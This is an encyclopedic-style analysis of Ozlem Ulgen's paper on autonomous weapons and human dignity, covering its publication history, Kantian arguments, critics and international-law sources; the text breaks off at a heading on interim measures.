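# Ozlem Ulgen's "Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons"

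## The paper, its author and its publication

*Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2020) is a paper by the international lawyer Ozlem Ulgen about weapons that can select and kill people without a human making the decision. A first version appeared as a conference paper in 2016. The subtitle is "Are We in Danger of Losing an 'Elementary Consideration of Humanity'?" The International Court of Justice uses the quoted phrase for basic humanitarian principles that bind states in peace and war. Ulgen counts human dignity among those principles and in effect answers yes. She argues that autonomous weapons deny the equality of persons, weaken the duty not to harm others, and debase human life by replacing human soldiers with machines. She takes her idea of dignity from Immanuel Kant, who held that a person's worth has no price and no equivalent.

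Ulgen was a Senior Lecturer in Law at Birmingham City University when she wrote the paper. She later became Reader in International Law and Ethics there, then moved to the University of Nottingham, where she had earned her doctorate. Nottingham lists her as an Associate Professor and a non-practising barrister who previously held posts at Sheffield and Aberdeen. Her publications, listed in the university's *Dr Ozlem Ulgen's Outputs*, go back to a 1997 article with N. White on the UN Security Council and military force. Most of her work since 2017 concerns autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence.

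Two of her other articles restate parts of the dignity argument and cite the 2016 paper. *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2017) sets out the philosophy at greater length. *"World Community Interest" Approach to Interim Measures on "Robot Weapons"* (hereafter "the Nuclear Tests article") came out in 2018, in the 2016 volume of the New Zealand Yearbook of International Law. In it, Ulgen proposes that the ICJ could order a state to stop using such weapons while a case is pending, much as it ordered France in 1973 to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia and New Zealand.

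She also works on the subject outside the university, as academic legal expert to the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems. The states parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to create this group for formal discussions on 16 December 2016, three months after the conference for which Ulgen wrote her paper. Its first meetings, due in August 2017, did not take place because states had not paid their contributions. According to her employer, the University of Nottingham, she has written reports on how to define these weapons and how to attribute human responsibility for them, and her work was "instrumental" in influencing the group before it adopted its Guiding Principles in 2019. She has also contributed to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and drafted parts of two technical standards for the Institute of Electrical and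 Electronics Engineers.

### What Ulgen counts as an autonomous weapon

Ulgen uses "autonomous weapon" more broadly than is usual. The term usually means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Her abstract covers machines with "varying degrees of autonomy" in targeting, attacking and inflicting lethal harm. She divides them into semi-autonomous weapons, which combine some automation with remote human control, and autonomous weapons, which acquire, track, select and attack targets without needing a human.

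Her example of the semi-autonomous class is the armed drone. The Nuclear Tests article describes how one such drone, the American MQ-9 Reaper, works. A pilot on the ground controls the take-off. The aircraft can then follow a flight path by itself, which is its only autonomous function, and the pilot takes over again for diversions, steering the camera and landing. An infrared sensor, cameras and a radar that works through smoke and cloud show the crew the ground, and people watching the video decide whether to release a bomb or a missile.

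Ulgen allows for semi-autonomous weapons that do much more than this. Borrowing a list from a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense, she says that such a weapon might track and identify potential targets, rank them, point them out to an operator, time the shot and guide the munition in its final approach. A human would still have to select the individual targets or the "specific target groups". That last phrase is broad enough to include someone who picks a group and lets the machine do the rest. That person decides much less than a Reaper crew watching one man on a screen, but both weapons count as semi-autonomous.

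Ulgen's example of the autonomous class is the US Navy's X-47B, an experimental unmanned aircraft that doesn't meet her own definition on the public information she relies on. The X-47B could take off and land by itself, and in 2015 it completed the first autonomous aerial refuelling, but none of this is targeting. Ulgen recognises this in the Nuclear Tests article, where she names acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets as the "critical functions" and says only that the X-47B "may conceivably" develop more autonomy in them. The example shows where she thinks the technology is heading. Her argument can still hold, since it concerns what such weapons would do to people if states used them, but the abstract identifies no actual weapon that belongs in its central class.

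The abstract also lists 3D-printed weapons and "bio-augmentation", which means improving the human mind and body with technologies such as neural implants. It's hard to see where either would go in a scheme based on how much the machine decides, because a printed gun still needs someone to pull the trigger and a soldier with an implant is still a human soldier.

Ulgen narrows the subject further by choice of target. She grants that states could use autonomous weapons against things, such as infrastructure, but says she is "primarily concerned" with lethal attacks on humans. A system that shoots down incoming missiles is therefore largely outside her subject, however autonomous it is. She defines "lethal harm" as injury, suffering or death, so the term also covers harm that doesn't kill.

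### Combatants, and why the law lets soldiers kill them

Many of the people such a weapon would attack are combatants. Under international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of armed conflict, a combatant is roughly any member of one side's armed forces other than medical staff and chaplains. Combatants have a right to take part in the fighting, so a soldier who kills an enemy soldier in battle while following the rules commits no crime, and his captors may not try him for it. In return, the enemy may kill him because of his role in an army whose strength it is entitled to reduce, even if he isn't threatening anyone at that moment. A soldier asleep in his barracks is ordinarily a lawful target. He stops being one if he surrenders, is captured, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or illness.

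Unlike combatants, civilians may be targeted only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The legal principle of distinction requires attackers to tell the two groups apart.

In the Nuclear Tests article, Ulgen follows the ICJ's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which held that the right not to be *arbitrarily* deprived of life still applies in war, but that humanitarian law determines what counts as arbitrary. If a police force used an autonomous weapon in peacetime, human rights law would continue to apply.

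Enemy soldiers have no right to be safe from attack in war, which is a problem for anyone who objects to autonomous weapons on behalf of the people they kill. If the law lets a rifleman shoot an enemy soldier, why should it forbid a machine to do the same? Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) raises this puzzle and answers that the right to life in war is a right not to be killed "arbitrarily, unaccountably, or otherwise inhumanely", and that we might better understand it as a right to dignity.

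Many supporters of a ban make the easier argument that using autonomous weapons is unlawful because they cannot tell civilians from combatants. As Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, this implies that a weapon that *can* tell them apart is acceptable. An argument from dignity, if it works, avoids this weakness because it covers combatants as well as civilians. But Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have had difficulty explaining why it should make a significant moral difference to a combatant's death whether the killer is a machine or a human.

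### From Riga to the Baltic Yearbook

The paper exists in more than one version, and people cite it under more than one date. It began as a paper for the twelfth annual conference of the European Society of International Law (ESIL), which the Riga Graduate School of Law hosted with the Latvian Constitutional Court on 8–10 September 2016. The theme, according to ESIL's *Riga, 8–10 September 2016*, was "How International Law Works in Times of Crisis". ESIL (2016) lists the paper as Conference Paper No. 15/2016, while Ulgen cites the same document as volume 8, number 9 of the ESIL Conference Paper Series, pages 1–19.

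She seems to have begun revising the paper almost at once. Both the article on Kantian ethics and the Nuclear Tests article describe it as forthcoming in a collection from Oxford University Press and mention an updated copy that she holds. A footnote in the Nuclear Tests article cites pages 24–5, but the paper has only nineteen pages, so she was most likely citing the longer draft.

The Oxford book was Ulrich and Ziemele's *How International Law Works in Times of Crisis* (2019), named after the conference. The publisher's description, which the ESIL Interest Group History of International Law (2019) posted on its blog that October, lists Ulgen as a contributor, but the table of contents has no chapter by her. Seven of the eleven Riga papers on ESIL's list did become chapters, on subjects from state immunity to the Paris climate agreement.

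"Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons" appeared in volume 17 of the Baltic Yearbook of International Law (pages 167–196) instead of in the Oxford book edited by Ineta Ziemele and George Ulrich. Ziemele was also the yearbook's editor-in-chief, so the paper may have moved from one of her projects to the other, though this is a guess.

Volume 17 of the yearbook is dated 2017/2018, but *New Volume* (2020), a notice on an international law blog, announced on 8 January 2020 that it had just come out, and the online edition followed on 20 December 2020. Birmingham City University's repository lists the article's acceptance date as 5 January 2018, while Nottingham's lists it as 5 December 2018. Ulgen deposited the article at Birmingham in February 2018, so the earlier date is more likely. In citations, "Ulgen 2016" means the conference paper and "Ulgen 2020" the yearbook article.

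The two repositories also carry different abstracts. Nottingham's is a light revision of Birmingham's, with "in this paper" changed to "in this chapter". The sentences that state the argument about dignity are almost identical in both, but the term for what the argument is about differs.

In the older abstract, Ulgen uses "robot weapons" as the general term and divides them into autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. When she then says that she will focus on "autonomous weapons and their impact on human dignity", the natural reading is that she is leaving aside semi-autonomous weapons such as drones. In the later abstract, she drops "robot weapons" and uses "autonomous weapons" both as the general term and as the name of one of the two kinds. To settle the ambiguity, she adds the parenthesis "both semi-autonomous and fully autonomous". She also changes the definition of semi-autonomous weapons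 from ones involving automation and remote control to ones with "some degree of autonomy" in the critical functions, along with some human input.

One reason to want the wider scope appears in the Nuclear Tests article, where Ulgen reports that Britain, France and the Netherlands had insisted on confining the UN talks to "emerging technologies". She complains that this could leave out drones and give each state too much freedom to classify its own weapons as outside any rules.

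But the wider scope creates a difficulty for the argument. A Reaper drone's crew decides whom to kill. If drones also offend against dignity, the offence can't consist only in the absence of a human decision. It must lie at least partly in something that drones and autonomous weapons share, such as the distance between the two sides or the safety that distance gives one of them. Skerker and colleagues similarly ask whether objections to autonomous weapons in general are distinct from the concerns people already have about long-distance weapons under human guidance.

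## The Kantian argument in two strands

Whether the moral wrong lies in the distance or in the missing human decision depends on what Ulgen takes from Kant. She starts from his formula of humanity, which requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "never simply as a means, but always at the same time as an end". Because of the word "simply", Kant has no objection to a passenger using a bus driver as a means of getting to work, as long as the passenger doesn't treat the driver as a mere thing.

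In the article on Kantian ethics, Ulgen explains the formula through two kinds of end. A relative end, such as a promotion or a hill that an army hopes to capture, matters only because someone wants it, and it can be replaced. An objective end matters whether or not anyone wants it, and is irreplaceable. People are objective ends, and dignity is the value they have as such. Ulgen concludes that nobody may put a relative end above an objective one.

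People have this value because they can reason and set moral rules for themselves. Ulgen stresses that the capacity is enough, so someone who acts irrationally or wickedly keeps his dignity. She says Kant's ethics covers even "unlawful combatants, or unjust enemies". An army therefore can't argue that enemy soldiers have lost their dignity by fighting for a bad cause.

### Dignity as an equal status

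The abstract of the 2016 paper states the conclusion of each strand, and the article on Kantian ethics supplies most of the steps. Put in order, the first strand goes roughly like this:

1. Every person has the same dignity, enemy soldiers included.
2. This status gives each person a right to equal treatment and a duty not to harm others.
3. An army that replaces its soldiers with autonomous weapons shields them from death and from having to decide to kill, while the people it attacks remain exposed.
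4. In doing so, it ranks the dignity of its own soldiers above that of its targets.
5. It also makes the duty not to harm easier to ignore, because nobody has to face the target and decide to harm him.
6. So autonomous weapons deny the equality of persons and weaken the duty not to harm.

The fourth step is a "hierarchy of human dignity", which Ulgen traces to the "lack of face-to-face killing". She says commanders, remote pilots, programmers and engineers avoid the decision to kill another human being and don't witness the consequences. In her view, replacing a soldier with a machine places the soldier's dignity above the target's. She considers protecting one's own soldiers no matter what a selfish, relative end.

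This argument has some force, but it confuses safety with worth. A soldier in a tank is much safer than the infantryman he fires at, and nobody thinks he has more dignity. A drone pilot at a base in Nevada is still a combatant, so the enemy may lawfully kill her if it can reach her. Both sides have the same rights even though one is more powerful, as in most wars. Shielding soldiers would create a hierarchy of dignity if it reflected a judgment that lives on the other side count for less. An army that accepted many mistaken killings to spare its own troops a small risk would be making that judgment, but it could do the same with ordinary artillery.

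In the Nuclear Tests article, Ulgen answers the philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser, who rejects fully autonomous weapons but argues that armies ought to use drones because they shouldn't expose soldiers to unnecessary risk. She replies that casualties are an expected and unavoidable part of war, so the risk isn't unnecessary. That seems too quick, since a casualty that a drone would have prevented was avoidable. She adds that replacing soldiers disregards the dignity they derive from a military code of discipline, courage and restraint. This appears to conflict with her claim in the other article that replacement raises soldiers' dignity. The two are compatible only if the claim here is about professional honour, which soldiers earn, and the other is about how an army treats people whose worth is in fact equal.

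Ulgen derives the duty not to harm from Kant's main test for moral rules, which asks whether everyone could adopt them. She says everyone can follow this one because human life doesn't require harm "apart from exceptional circumstances of warfare", emergencies, medical treatment and self-defence. But armies would use these weapons in war, and if war already suspends the duty, the weapons can't weaken it. The fifth step therefore works only if part of the duty still applies in war. That part is most likely a duty to do no more harm than necessary, which means accepting surrenders, sparing the wounded and calling off attacks that have become pointless. This requires restraint, which is the subject of the second strand.

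### Dignity as respectful treatment

The second strand concerns what happens between the killer and the person who dies:

1. A person is an objective end, which nothing can replace.
2. To respect a person even while killing him, the killer must be able to grasp what he is destroying and to hold back.
3. This takes "human central thinking activities".
4. Machines don't have them.
5. So an army that replaces soldiers with autonomous weapons debases human life and fails to treat its targets with respect.

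Ulgen introduced the phrase "human central thinking activities" in the 2016 paper and uses it in both later articles. It covers the ability to feel, think and evaluate, and the capacity to live by values under which violence is not the norm between people. She grants that soldiers reason automatically when they obey an order or react to an incoming threat, and that machines can outperform them at this. In her view, machines lack the deliberative reasoning of a commander who estimates how many civilians an attack will kill, judges the number excessive and cancels the attack. Humans can also "pull back at the last minute", sometimes because of fear, shame or empathy.

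Ulgen's later chapter *AI and the Crisis of the Self* adds Kant's distinction between determinant and reflective judgement. Determinant judgement means applying a known rule to a case that plainly falls under it, while reflective judgement means starting with the case and having to find the rule. She thinks only humans are capable of reflective judgement. Suppose a soldier comes across an enemy who is bathing in a river and can't reach his rifle. The soldier knows the rule that lets him shoot. If he lets the man go, he has found a consideration that the rule left out.

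Parts of this have dated because Ulgen was describing the software of 2016 and 2017. Software that can interpret an unfamiliar situation, weigh considerations and decline to proceed is no longer unusual. Her argument now has to rely more on feeling and awareness, since a machine could perhaps reach the right answer without grasping that a life was at stake. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, gives four reasons to deny that the capacity for emotion is a morally relevant difference between soldiers and machines. He also warns that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question.

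The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which other writers share. On the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who hold that letting a programmed machine "decide" to kill abandons the concept of human dignity. They distinguish this from accidents, in which machines have always killed people. But for a reader who doubts the premise, they restate the conclusion here more than they defend it.

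### Saved lives and irrational soldiers

Ulgen responds to the objection that autonomous weapons would save lives if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers, so it would be odd to reject them out of respect for human life. She answers partly on the facts, saying that people put too much faith in precision and that drones have done more harm than their reputation for accuracy suggests. She also calls the argument speculative and says it leaves out how the law of war limits harm, through common rules that depend on interaction between human combatants and human targets. She doubts claims that the machines would save money, since making them predictable and lawful would be very expensive.

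Her deeper answer, in the article on Kantian ethics, is that counting lives treats those sacrificed to save more people as objects. She writes that killing someone in the hope of preventing further harm is "insufficiently morally grounded" to override his dignity. This would explain why better technology can't make the weapons acceptable, but it rules out far too much, since soldiers with rifles also kill in the hope of preventing further harm. Ulgen herself notes that the rule of proportionality in humanitarian law weighs civilian deaths against military advantage, so the law she wants machines to obey already involves some of the counting she objects to.

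The other argument, made by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, is that soldiers get tired, frightened and vengeful, and that these states lead some of them to commit atrocities that a robot wouldn't. Ulgen discusses the assumptions behind this in the 2016 paper and repeats her answer in the Nuclear Tests article. She argues that humans have the rational capacity to stop themselves from acting unethically, and that emotions such as shame and fear may restrain a soldier as well as provoke him. She adds that people write the software, and may build in a defective ethics or none at all.

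The point about software is good because a thousand machines given a cruel instruction would all carry it out. The point about capacity is weaker. On Kant's account, people deserve respect because they can reason, even if they never reason well. But soldiers' capacity for restraint doesn't protect villagers from a massacre unless the soldiers use it. How often soldiers restrain themselves, compared with a given machine, is a factual question that philosophy can't settle.

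### One soldier and four weapons

In the 2016 abstract, Ulgen observes that a missile fired from a machine has replaced the bullet fired from a rifle, and asks what makes the new weapons different. One way to answer is to compare the old and new weapons used against the same victim, such as a soldier standing guard alone at a remote post. He is armed and isn't surrendering, and the law allows the other side to kill him.

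A rifleman could shoot the sentry from 200 metres away. An officer 500 kilometres away could launch a missile at the post, knowing that someone guards it but nothing about that person. A drone crew could watch him on a screen for an hour and then fire. Or a commander could send an autonomous weapon into the area to attack anyone who fits the profile of an enemy soldier, and the weapon could find him.

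| What the argument objects to | Rifle | Long-range missile | Piloted drone | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The army kills him for a relative end | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| His attackers are out of his reach | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human attacker sees him | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No human can hold back once he is in view | No | Yes | No, until the crew fires | Yes |
| No human chooses him as the target | No | Partly: the officer chose the post | No | Yes |

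The objection about relative ends applies to all four killings. If accepted without qualification, it leads to pacifism, which Ulgen doesn't defend. She relies throughout on a body of law that permits soldiers to kill.

In the first strand, the hierarchy of dignity depends on the attackers being out of reach. This objection doesn't apply to a rifleman, but it applies to missiles and drones as much as to autonomous weapons. Armies killed from beyond their enemies' reach long before weapons were programmed, so the first strand is an argument against one-sided killing at a distance in general.

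Under the second strand, respect requires human judgment and the chance of restraint, so the results differ. The drone meets this requirement because its crew sees the guard, thinks about him and can decide to wait. It arguably does better than the missile, whose launching officer knows only a set of coordinates, while the autonomous weapon does not meet the requirement at all.

So the two strands don't apply to the same weapons. In the revised abstract, Ulgen extends the whole argument to semi-autonomous weapons, but only the first strand can support that extension on its own. The second also needs some fault in the drone crew, and Ulgen offers one in *AI and the Crisis of the Self*. She cites research and journalism on remote pilots as evidence that they think less deeply, disengage morally and feel less inhibited about killing. If that's right, the crew has the capacity for judgment, but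 its working conditions wear that capacity down. This fault depends on how militaries run their drones, and better training or shorter shifts might correct it. The article on Kantian ethics also leaves room for a machine that may only "track and identify" people, which is much of what a semi-autonomous weapon does.

An argument against autonomy alone would need to explain why a human must choose the target. Skerker and colleagues give a reason that isn't Ulgen's. They propose that combatants have a "martial contract" under which each gives up his right not to be attacked, but only to other humans. On their view, an army can't pass the resulting privilege to a machine, which doesn't understand the value of a life, so it wrongs the guard by sending one. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggests something similar when it derives the rules of conduct in war from Kant's duty to recognise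 the humanity of everyone in the fight.

The contract would permit the rifle and the drone, and probably the missile too, since a human launches it. But nobody actually agreed to the contract. If someone asked the guard for his terms, he might care more about whether the weapon would detect his raised hands than about whether his attacker was human.

### Bullets, quick deaths and responsible machines

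In Defense One, Patrick Lin objects to the demand for respect. Nobody expects a bullet or a guided missile to be considerate before it strikes, or a military dog to reflect on the morality of biting. They have no capacity for moral reflection, so it is a "category mistake" to hold them to a standard that requires it. Lin thinks the same may be true of autonomous weapons. He also doubts that soldiers meet the standard, since few think about an enemy's hopes and fears as they pull the trigger, and some act out of hatred.

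The best reply is that the demand for respect falls on the people who use the weapon, so it applies to the rifleman, who can respect the guard, and not to his bullet. Ulgen doesn't make this reply to Lin directly, but it fits her view, in the article on Kantian ethics, that responsibility for following Kant's rule "resides with humans" who design and deploy the machine. Lin recognises that if humans carry the duty, perhaps they can fulfil it in advance by reflecting carefully when they design the weapon and authorise its use. Anyone who finds that inadequate must say that respect requires a decision about this particular man. But the officer who launched the missile never made such a decision, and most people who oppose autonomous weapons don't think that every such missile strike violates dignity.

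Lin also gives an argument for the other side. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, partly because it treated the passengers as objects, as if they were parts of the plane. A computer that stores people as ones and zeros might be objectionable for a similar reason. But the passengers were innocent and the guard is a lawful target, and Lin concedes that the parallel isn't obvious.

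A different worry about Ulgen's second strand is that it considers who kills but not what the dying person goes through. Koch (2022), in *Human Dignity and "Autonomous" Robotics*, points out that imprecise weapons have left countless soldiers to die slowly without medical care, their bodies failing in front of others. If dying this way is degrading, a weapon that killed at once might be an improvement, and an autonomous weapon that did so might even be preferable on grounds of dignity.

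One reply is that speed and precision come from sensors and guidance. A piloted drone can carry the same missile, so the guard could die just as quickly if a human made the decision. Koch also argues, closer to Ulgen's position, that whoever kills a human being should at least be aware of doing so. A machine without consciousness can't be, and for it killing a man is no different from moving a pile of stones or potatoes. An army that uses such a machine chooses to kill him without the recognition it owes him.

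Koch admits that the argument needs "another intuition" and "probably stands on shaky ground", and he advises campaigners for a ban to give weight to other arguments, especially about security risks. He also warns against complaining that autonomous weapons reduce people to data points, because other military systems do that too, and armies that have used those systems successfully won't give them up. The same caution seems right for the second premise of Ulgen's second strand, which rests on much the same intuition.

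Ulgen's argument is hardest to defend when a machine behaves well. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, proposes that an attack in a just war shows basic respect if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, doesn't target non-combatants and minimises incidental harm to them. A machine meets this standard if it acts as a responsible combatant would, regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside it. Kahn doesn't claim that any weapon in existence when he wrote met this standard.

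Kahn argues from a series of cases. In the first, an officer in a just war must capture a position, and the only troops available will probably attack civilians. She also has advanced autonomous weapons that can tell civilians from soldiers very reliably. Kahn thinks she may use them, and that she must if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of non-combatants. In the last case, a well-behaved company is also available, but the machines are even more accurate, and he thinks she must still send the machines.

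Kahn takes seriously the feeling that such a killing treats soldiers like vermin. Most of us would happily send a robot to clear rats out of a derelict building, but many of us balk when the targets are people. He grants that using the machine expresses contempt for the combatants it kills. But he considers contempt a lesser violation of dignity than failing to protect civilians, and holds that avoiding the graver violation takes priority. He admits that he asserts this ranking "rather dogmatically".

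Heyns (2017), a human rights lawyer, argues that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy even if machines come to surpass human targeting and could save many lives. Ulgen doesn't address Kahn, but her premises suggest another reply. If a person's worth has no equivalent, the officer can't protect the civilians by treating the soldiers with contempt. That reply is consistent, but it has a serious drawback. In the second case, it means leaving civilians to be brutalised so that enemy soldiers won't be killed by a machine.

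A more practical reply, also not Ulgen's, is that Kahn gives the officer too few options. She could let the machine identify the targets and have a person approve each attack, which would keep the human decision and most of the accuracy. Kahn's dilemma returns only if the enemy jams the radio link or the fight moves too fast for human approval, which are also the conditions in which an army would most want a fully autonomous weapon.

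## Elementary considerations of humanity as a source of law

Kahn's officer could accept Kant's account of dignity and still ask which law forbids her to use autonomous weapons. Ulgen looks for that law in the "elementary considerations of humanity", a phrase she quotes in her title. According to her abstract, international courts have recognised human dignity as part of these considerations, which apply in war and peace. If she's right, and if the considerations bind states by themselves, an army may not use a weapon that violates dignity, even if no treaty mentions it.

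### The phrase in three decisions

The phrase "elementary considerations of humanity" comes from the International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). On 22 October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in a strait off the Albanian coast, and more than forty sailors died. Britain never proved who had laid the mines, but the Court concluded that Albania must have known about them, because it was watching the strait closely and the nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore. When the Court's experts had a blacked-out boat sail past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, people on shore could see and hear it.

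Albanian lookouts reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, but nobody warned the ships. Britain could not rely on the obvious treaty, the eighth Hague Convention of 1907, because it applies only in wartime. The Court instead based Albania's duty to warn on "certain general and well-recognized principles". These were "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war", the freedom of shipping, and each state's duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory against the rights of other states. The passage is on page 22 of the judgment, which has no paragraph numbers.

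This is weak support for a source of law. The Court didn't explain where elementary considerations of humanity come from, and it had no need to, because Albania's own lawyer had accepted that Albania would be responsible if it had known about the mines in time to warn shipping. Nor did the Court mention dignity. The comparison between peace and war is also a problem for anyone who wants to use the phrase against a weapon, since it implies that states are held to a lower standard of humanity once they are fighting.

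Ulgen has better support in the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). Nicaragua had sued the United States for mining its ports and backing the contra rebels. Because a United States reservation about multilateral treaties limited the Court's jurisdiction, the Court decided much of the case under customary law, the unwritten law that states form through their general practice. In paragraph 215, it quoted the Corfu Channel passage and held that a state violates the principles behind the 1907 convention if it mines waters open to foreign ships without warning them, as the United States had done.

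Paragraph 218 matters more for dignity. It concerns Article 3, which is identical in all four Geneva Conventions and which states wrote for civil wars. The Court held that its rules are also a minimum for international wars, because they reflect elementary considerations of humanity. One of these rules forbids "outrages upon personal dignity", so Ulgen has legal authority for claiming that dignity belongs among the considerations, at least in the form Article 3 gives it.

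The third decision is the 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which the UN General Assembly requested. In paragraph 79, the Court said that many humanitarian rules are so fundamental to respect for the human person and to elementary considerations of humanity that every state must observe them, whether or not it has ratified the treaties. But this didn't settle the Assembly's question. As Ulgen reports in the Nuclear Tests article, the Court concluded in paragraph 105 that using nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to humanitarian law, but couldn't decide whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote carried it. Ulgen calls the indecision a "significant shortcoming".

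In all three decisions the Court used the phrase to extend existing treaty rules. Albania had to warn ships in peacetime much as the 1907 convention would have required in war. The rules for civil wars became a minimum for other wars, and treaty rules came to bind states that had not joined the treaties. Ulgen has a harder task, because no treaty requires a human to decide whom a weapon kills.

### The Martens Clause and the treaties on dignity

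The Martens Clause looks more promising, since states wrote it for cases that their treaties don't cover. The Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899, and it appears in the preambles of the 1899 and 1907 Hague conventions on land warfare. The modern version is Article 1(2) of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Where no agreement applies, it protects civilians and combatants under principles of international law derived from "established custom, from the principles of humanity and ...".

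In the article on Kantian ethics, Ulgen writes that the clause expresses dignity "as an elementary consideration of humanity". This is an interpretation, because the clause contains neither the word "dignity" nor the Court's phrase, but it is a reasonable one. The principles of humanity must have some content, and since 1945 states have often used the word "dignity" to explain why people matter.

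Ulgen cites many international instruments and national constitutions that refer to human dignity. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights opens with the "inherent dignity" of all members of the human family, and its first article describes people as free and equal in dignity and rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to respect the dignity of prisoners. The conventions on torture, children and disability also refer to dignity, as do the constitutions of Spain, Germany and South Africa. Germany's parliament may not amend the state's duty to protect dignity.

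Ulgen's later chapter *AI and the Crisis of the Self* describes how courts have interpreted these provisions. Germany's constitutional court derives from dignity a right to a minimum existence, which includes some part in social and political life. It also holds that people keep their dignity whatever they have done, and Ulgen's citations for this include the 2006 decision on hijacked airliners. South Africa's constitutional court has used dignity to protect family life and access to housing. These decisions show that judges can apply dignity as law, but they concern what a state owes people under its own authority, who are in a different position from enemy soldiers on a battlefield.

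It is less clear how much of this is in the 2016 paper. Its abstract refers to "ICJ and other international jurisprudence" but names no case, treaty or constitution, and Ulgen makes the same general claim in the abstract of the published version. The title quotes Corfu Channel, and the words "in war and peace" echo the same sentence of that judgment. The treaties and constitutions come from the article on Kantian ethics, and the discussion of the nuclear weapons opinion comes from the Nuclear Tests article, which also cites the Nicaragua case, but for points about jurisdiction and interim measures. Ulgen may well have used the same material in 2016, but the abstract doesn't establish that she did.

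### Can humanity forbid a weapon by itself?

*Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) discusses the accepted sources of international law, which are treaties, custom and general principles of law. Custom requires consistent practice by states and a belief among them that the law obliges them to act that way. "Elementary considerations of humanity" is not one of these sources, so a lawyer who relies on the phrase has to say which source it belongs to.

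Saxon thinks one could arguably trace dignity to any of these. He settles on treaty law, and describes dignity as a "guiding concept" from the UN Charter that states must use when they apply their other rules. Citing the US Defense Department's manual on the law of war, he adds that general principles help people interpret specific rules and guide their behaviour where no specific rule applies. Ulgen needs the second of these functions, but guiding a soldier in an unforeseen situation is much less than banning a type of weapon.

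In a 2000 article, the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese defended a strict reading of the Martens Clause. He thought it began as a diplomatic device to get past a dispute over occupied territory, and that it never made humanity and public conscience separate sources of law. At most, in his view, courts should interpret doubtful rules humanely, and may accept somewhat less state practice as proof of a custom when humanity is at stake. The International Court of Justice gave this reading some support in paragraph 52 of its 1996 opinion, where it observed that states make weapons illegal by prohibiting them, and that a weapon isn't illegal merely because nobody has authorised it.

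Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen took the broad view in his dissent from the same opinion. He held that the clause made the principles of humanity part of international law and left their content to be worked out as conditions changed. This reading fits the text better in one respect, because the clause lists humanity alongside custom, which would be pointless if humanity had no effect until it became custom. Ulgen quotes the majority's statement in paragraph 78 that the clause had been an effective way of dealing with the rapid evolution of military technology. She holds that weapons with little or no human control must satisfy the principles of humanity and public conscience.

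Even the broad reading of the clause probably doesn't fully support Ulgen's argument. Shahabuddeen wanted to prohibit nuclear weapons because they could destroy the human species and harm later generations, and he thought this outweighed a state's interest in defending itself. An autonomous weapon that kills one sentry poses neither danger. The majority didn't derive a complete ban on nuclear weapons from the clause, so it's hard to see the same court using it alone to ban a machine whose physical effects may be identical to a rifleman's.

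Custom is another possible basis for a prohibition, and Cassese's concession about state practice would make it easier to establish. Ulgen sees an "emerging" legal conviction among states that want to prohibit autonomous weapons in advance, and she counted nineteen such states by July 2017. But a state that asks for a new treaty usually thinks existing law is not enough, which is nearly the opposite of believing that the law already forbids the weapon. Saxon also notes that when a custom forms quickly, the states whose interests it specially affects have to take part, and here those would include the states developing such technology. Of the developers Ulgen names, Pakistan was among the nineteen, but the United States, Britain, China and India were not.

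### Dignity and the lawful target

Even if elementary considerations of humanity bind states and include dignity, the law still allows the other side to kill the sentry at his remote post, so it isn't obvious what his dignity forbids.

Read strictly, the law on dignity gives the sentry little protection. Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions protects people taking no active part in the fighting, including soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Article 75 of the First Additional Protocol, which Ulgen cites among the common rules of war, protects people in the enemy's power. The drafters had in mind prisoners whom guards humiliate or abuse, and the sentry is not a prisoner. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held that humanitarian law is the test of whether a killing in war is arbitrary. A strict lawyer would add that it is also the test of whether the killing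 is undignified.

Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, disputes that last step. He argues that when a computer determines who lives or dies in war, lawyers must consider the right to dignity as well as the right to life. The 1996 opinion does not rule this out, since its passage on arbitrary killing concerns only the right to life. Perišić (2025), in *Killed by Robot or Human*, likewise treats dignity as a matter of human rights law, separate from doubts about whether the weapons can distinguish civilians or avoid excessive harm to them.

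The law already forbids some ways of killing or injuring lawful targets, so the strict lawyer can't simply reply that the sentry may be killed anyway. An army may shoot him but may not poison him, and a 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. Ulgen cites both rules, and the second is a useful precedent because states agreed to it before any army had used such a laser in war. But both rules concern what a weapon does to the victim's body, and states adopted them by treaty. A rule about who decides to kill would be a new kind of rule. A treaty could create one, but a court would have to derive it from very general wording.

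### Interim measures and the claim by Pakistan

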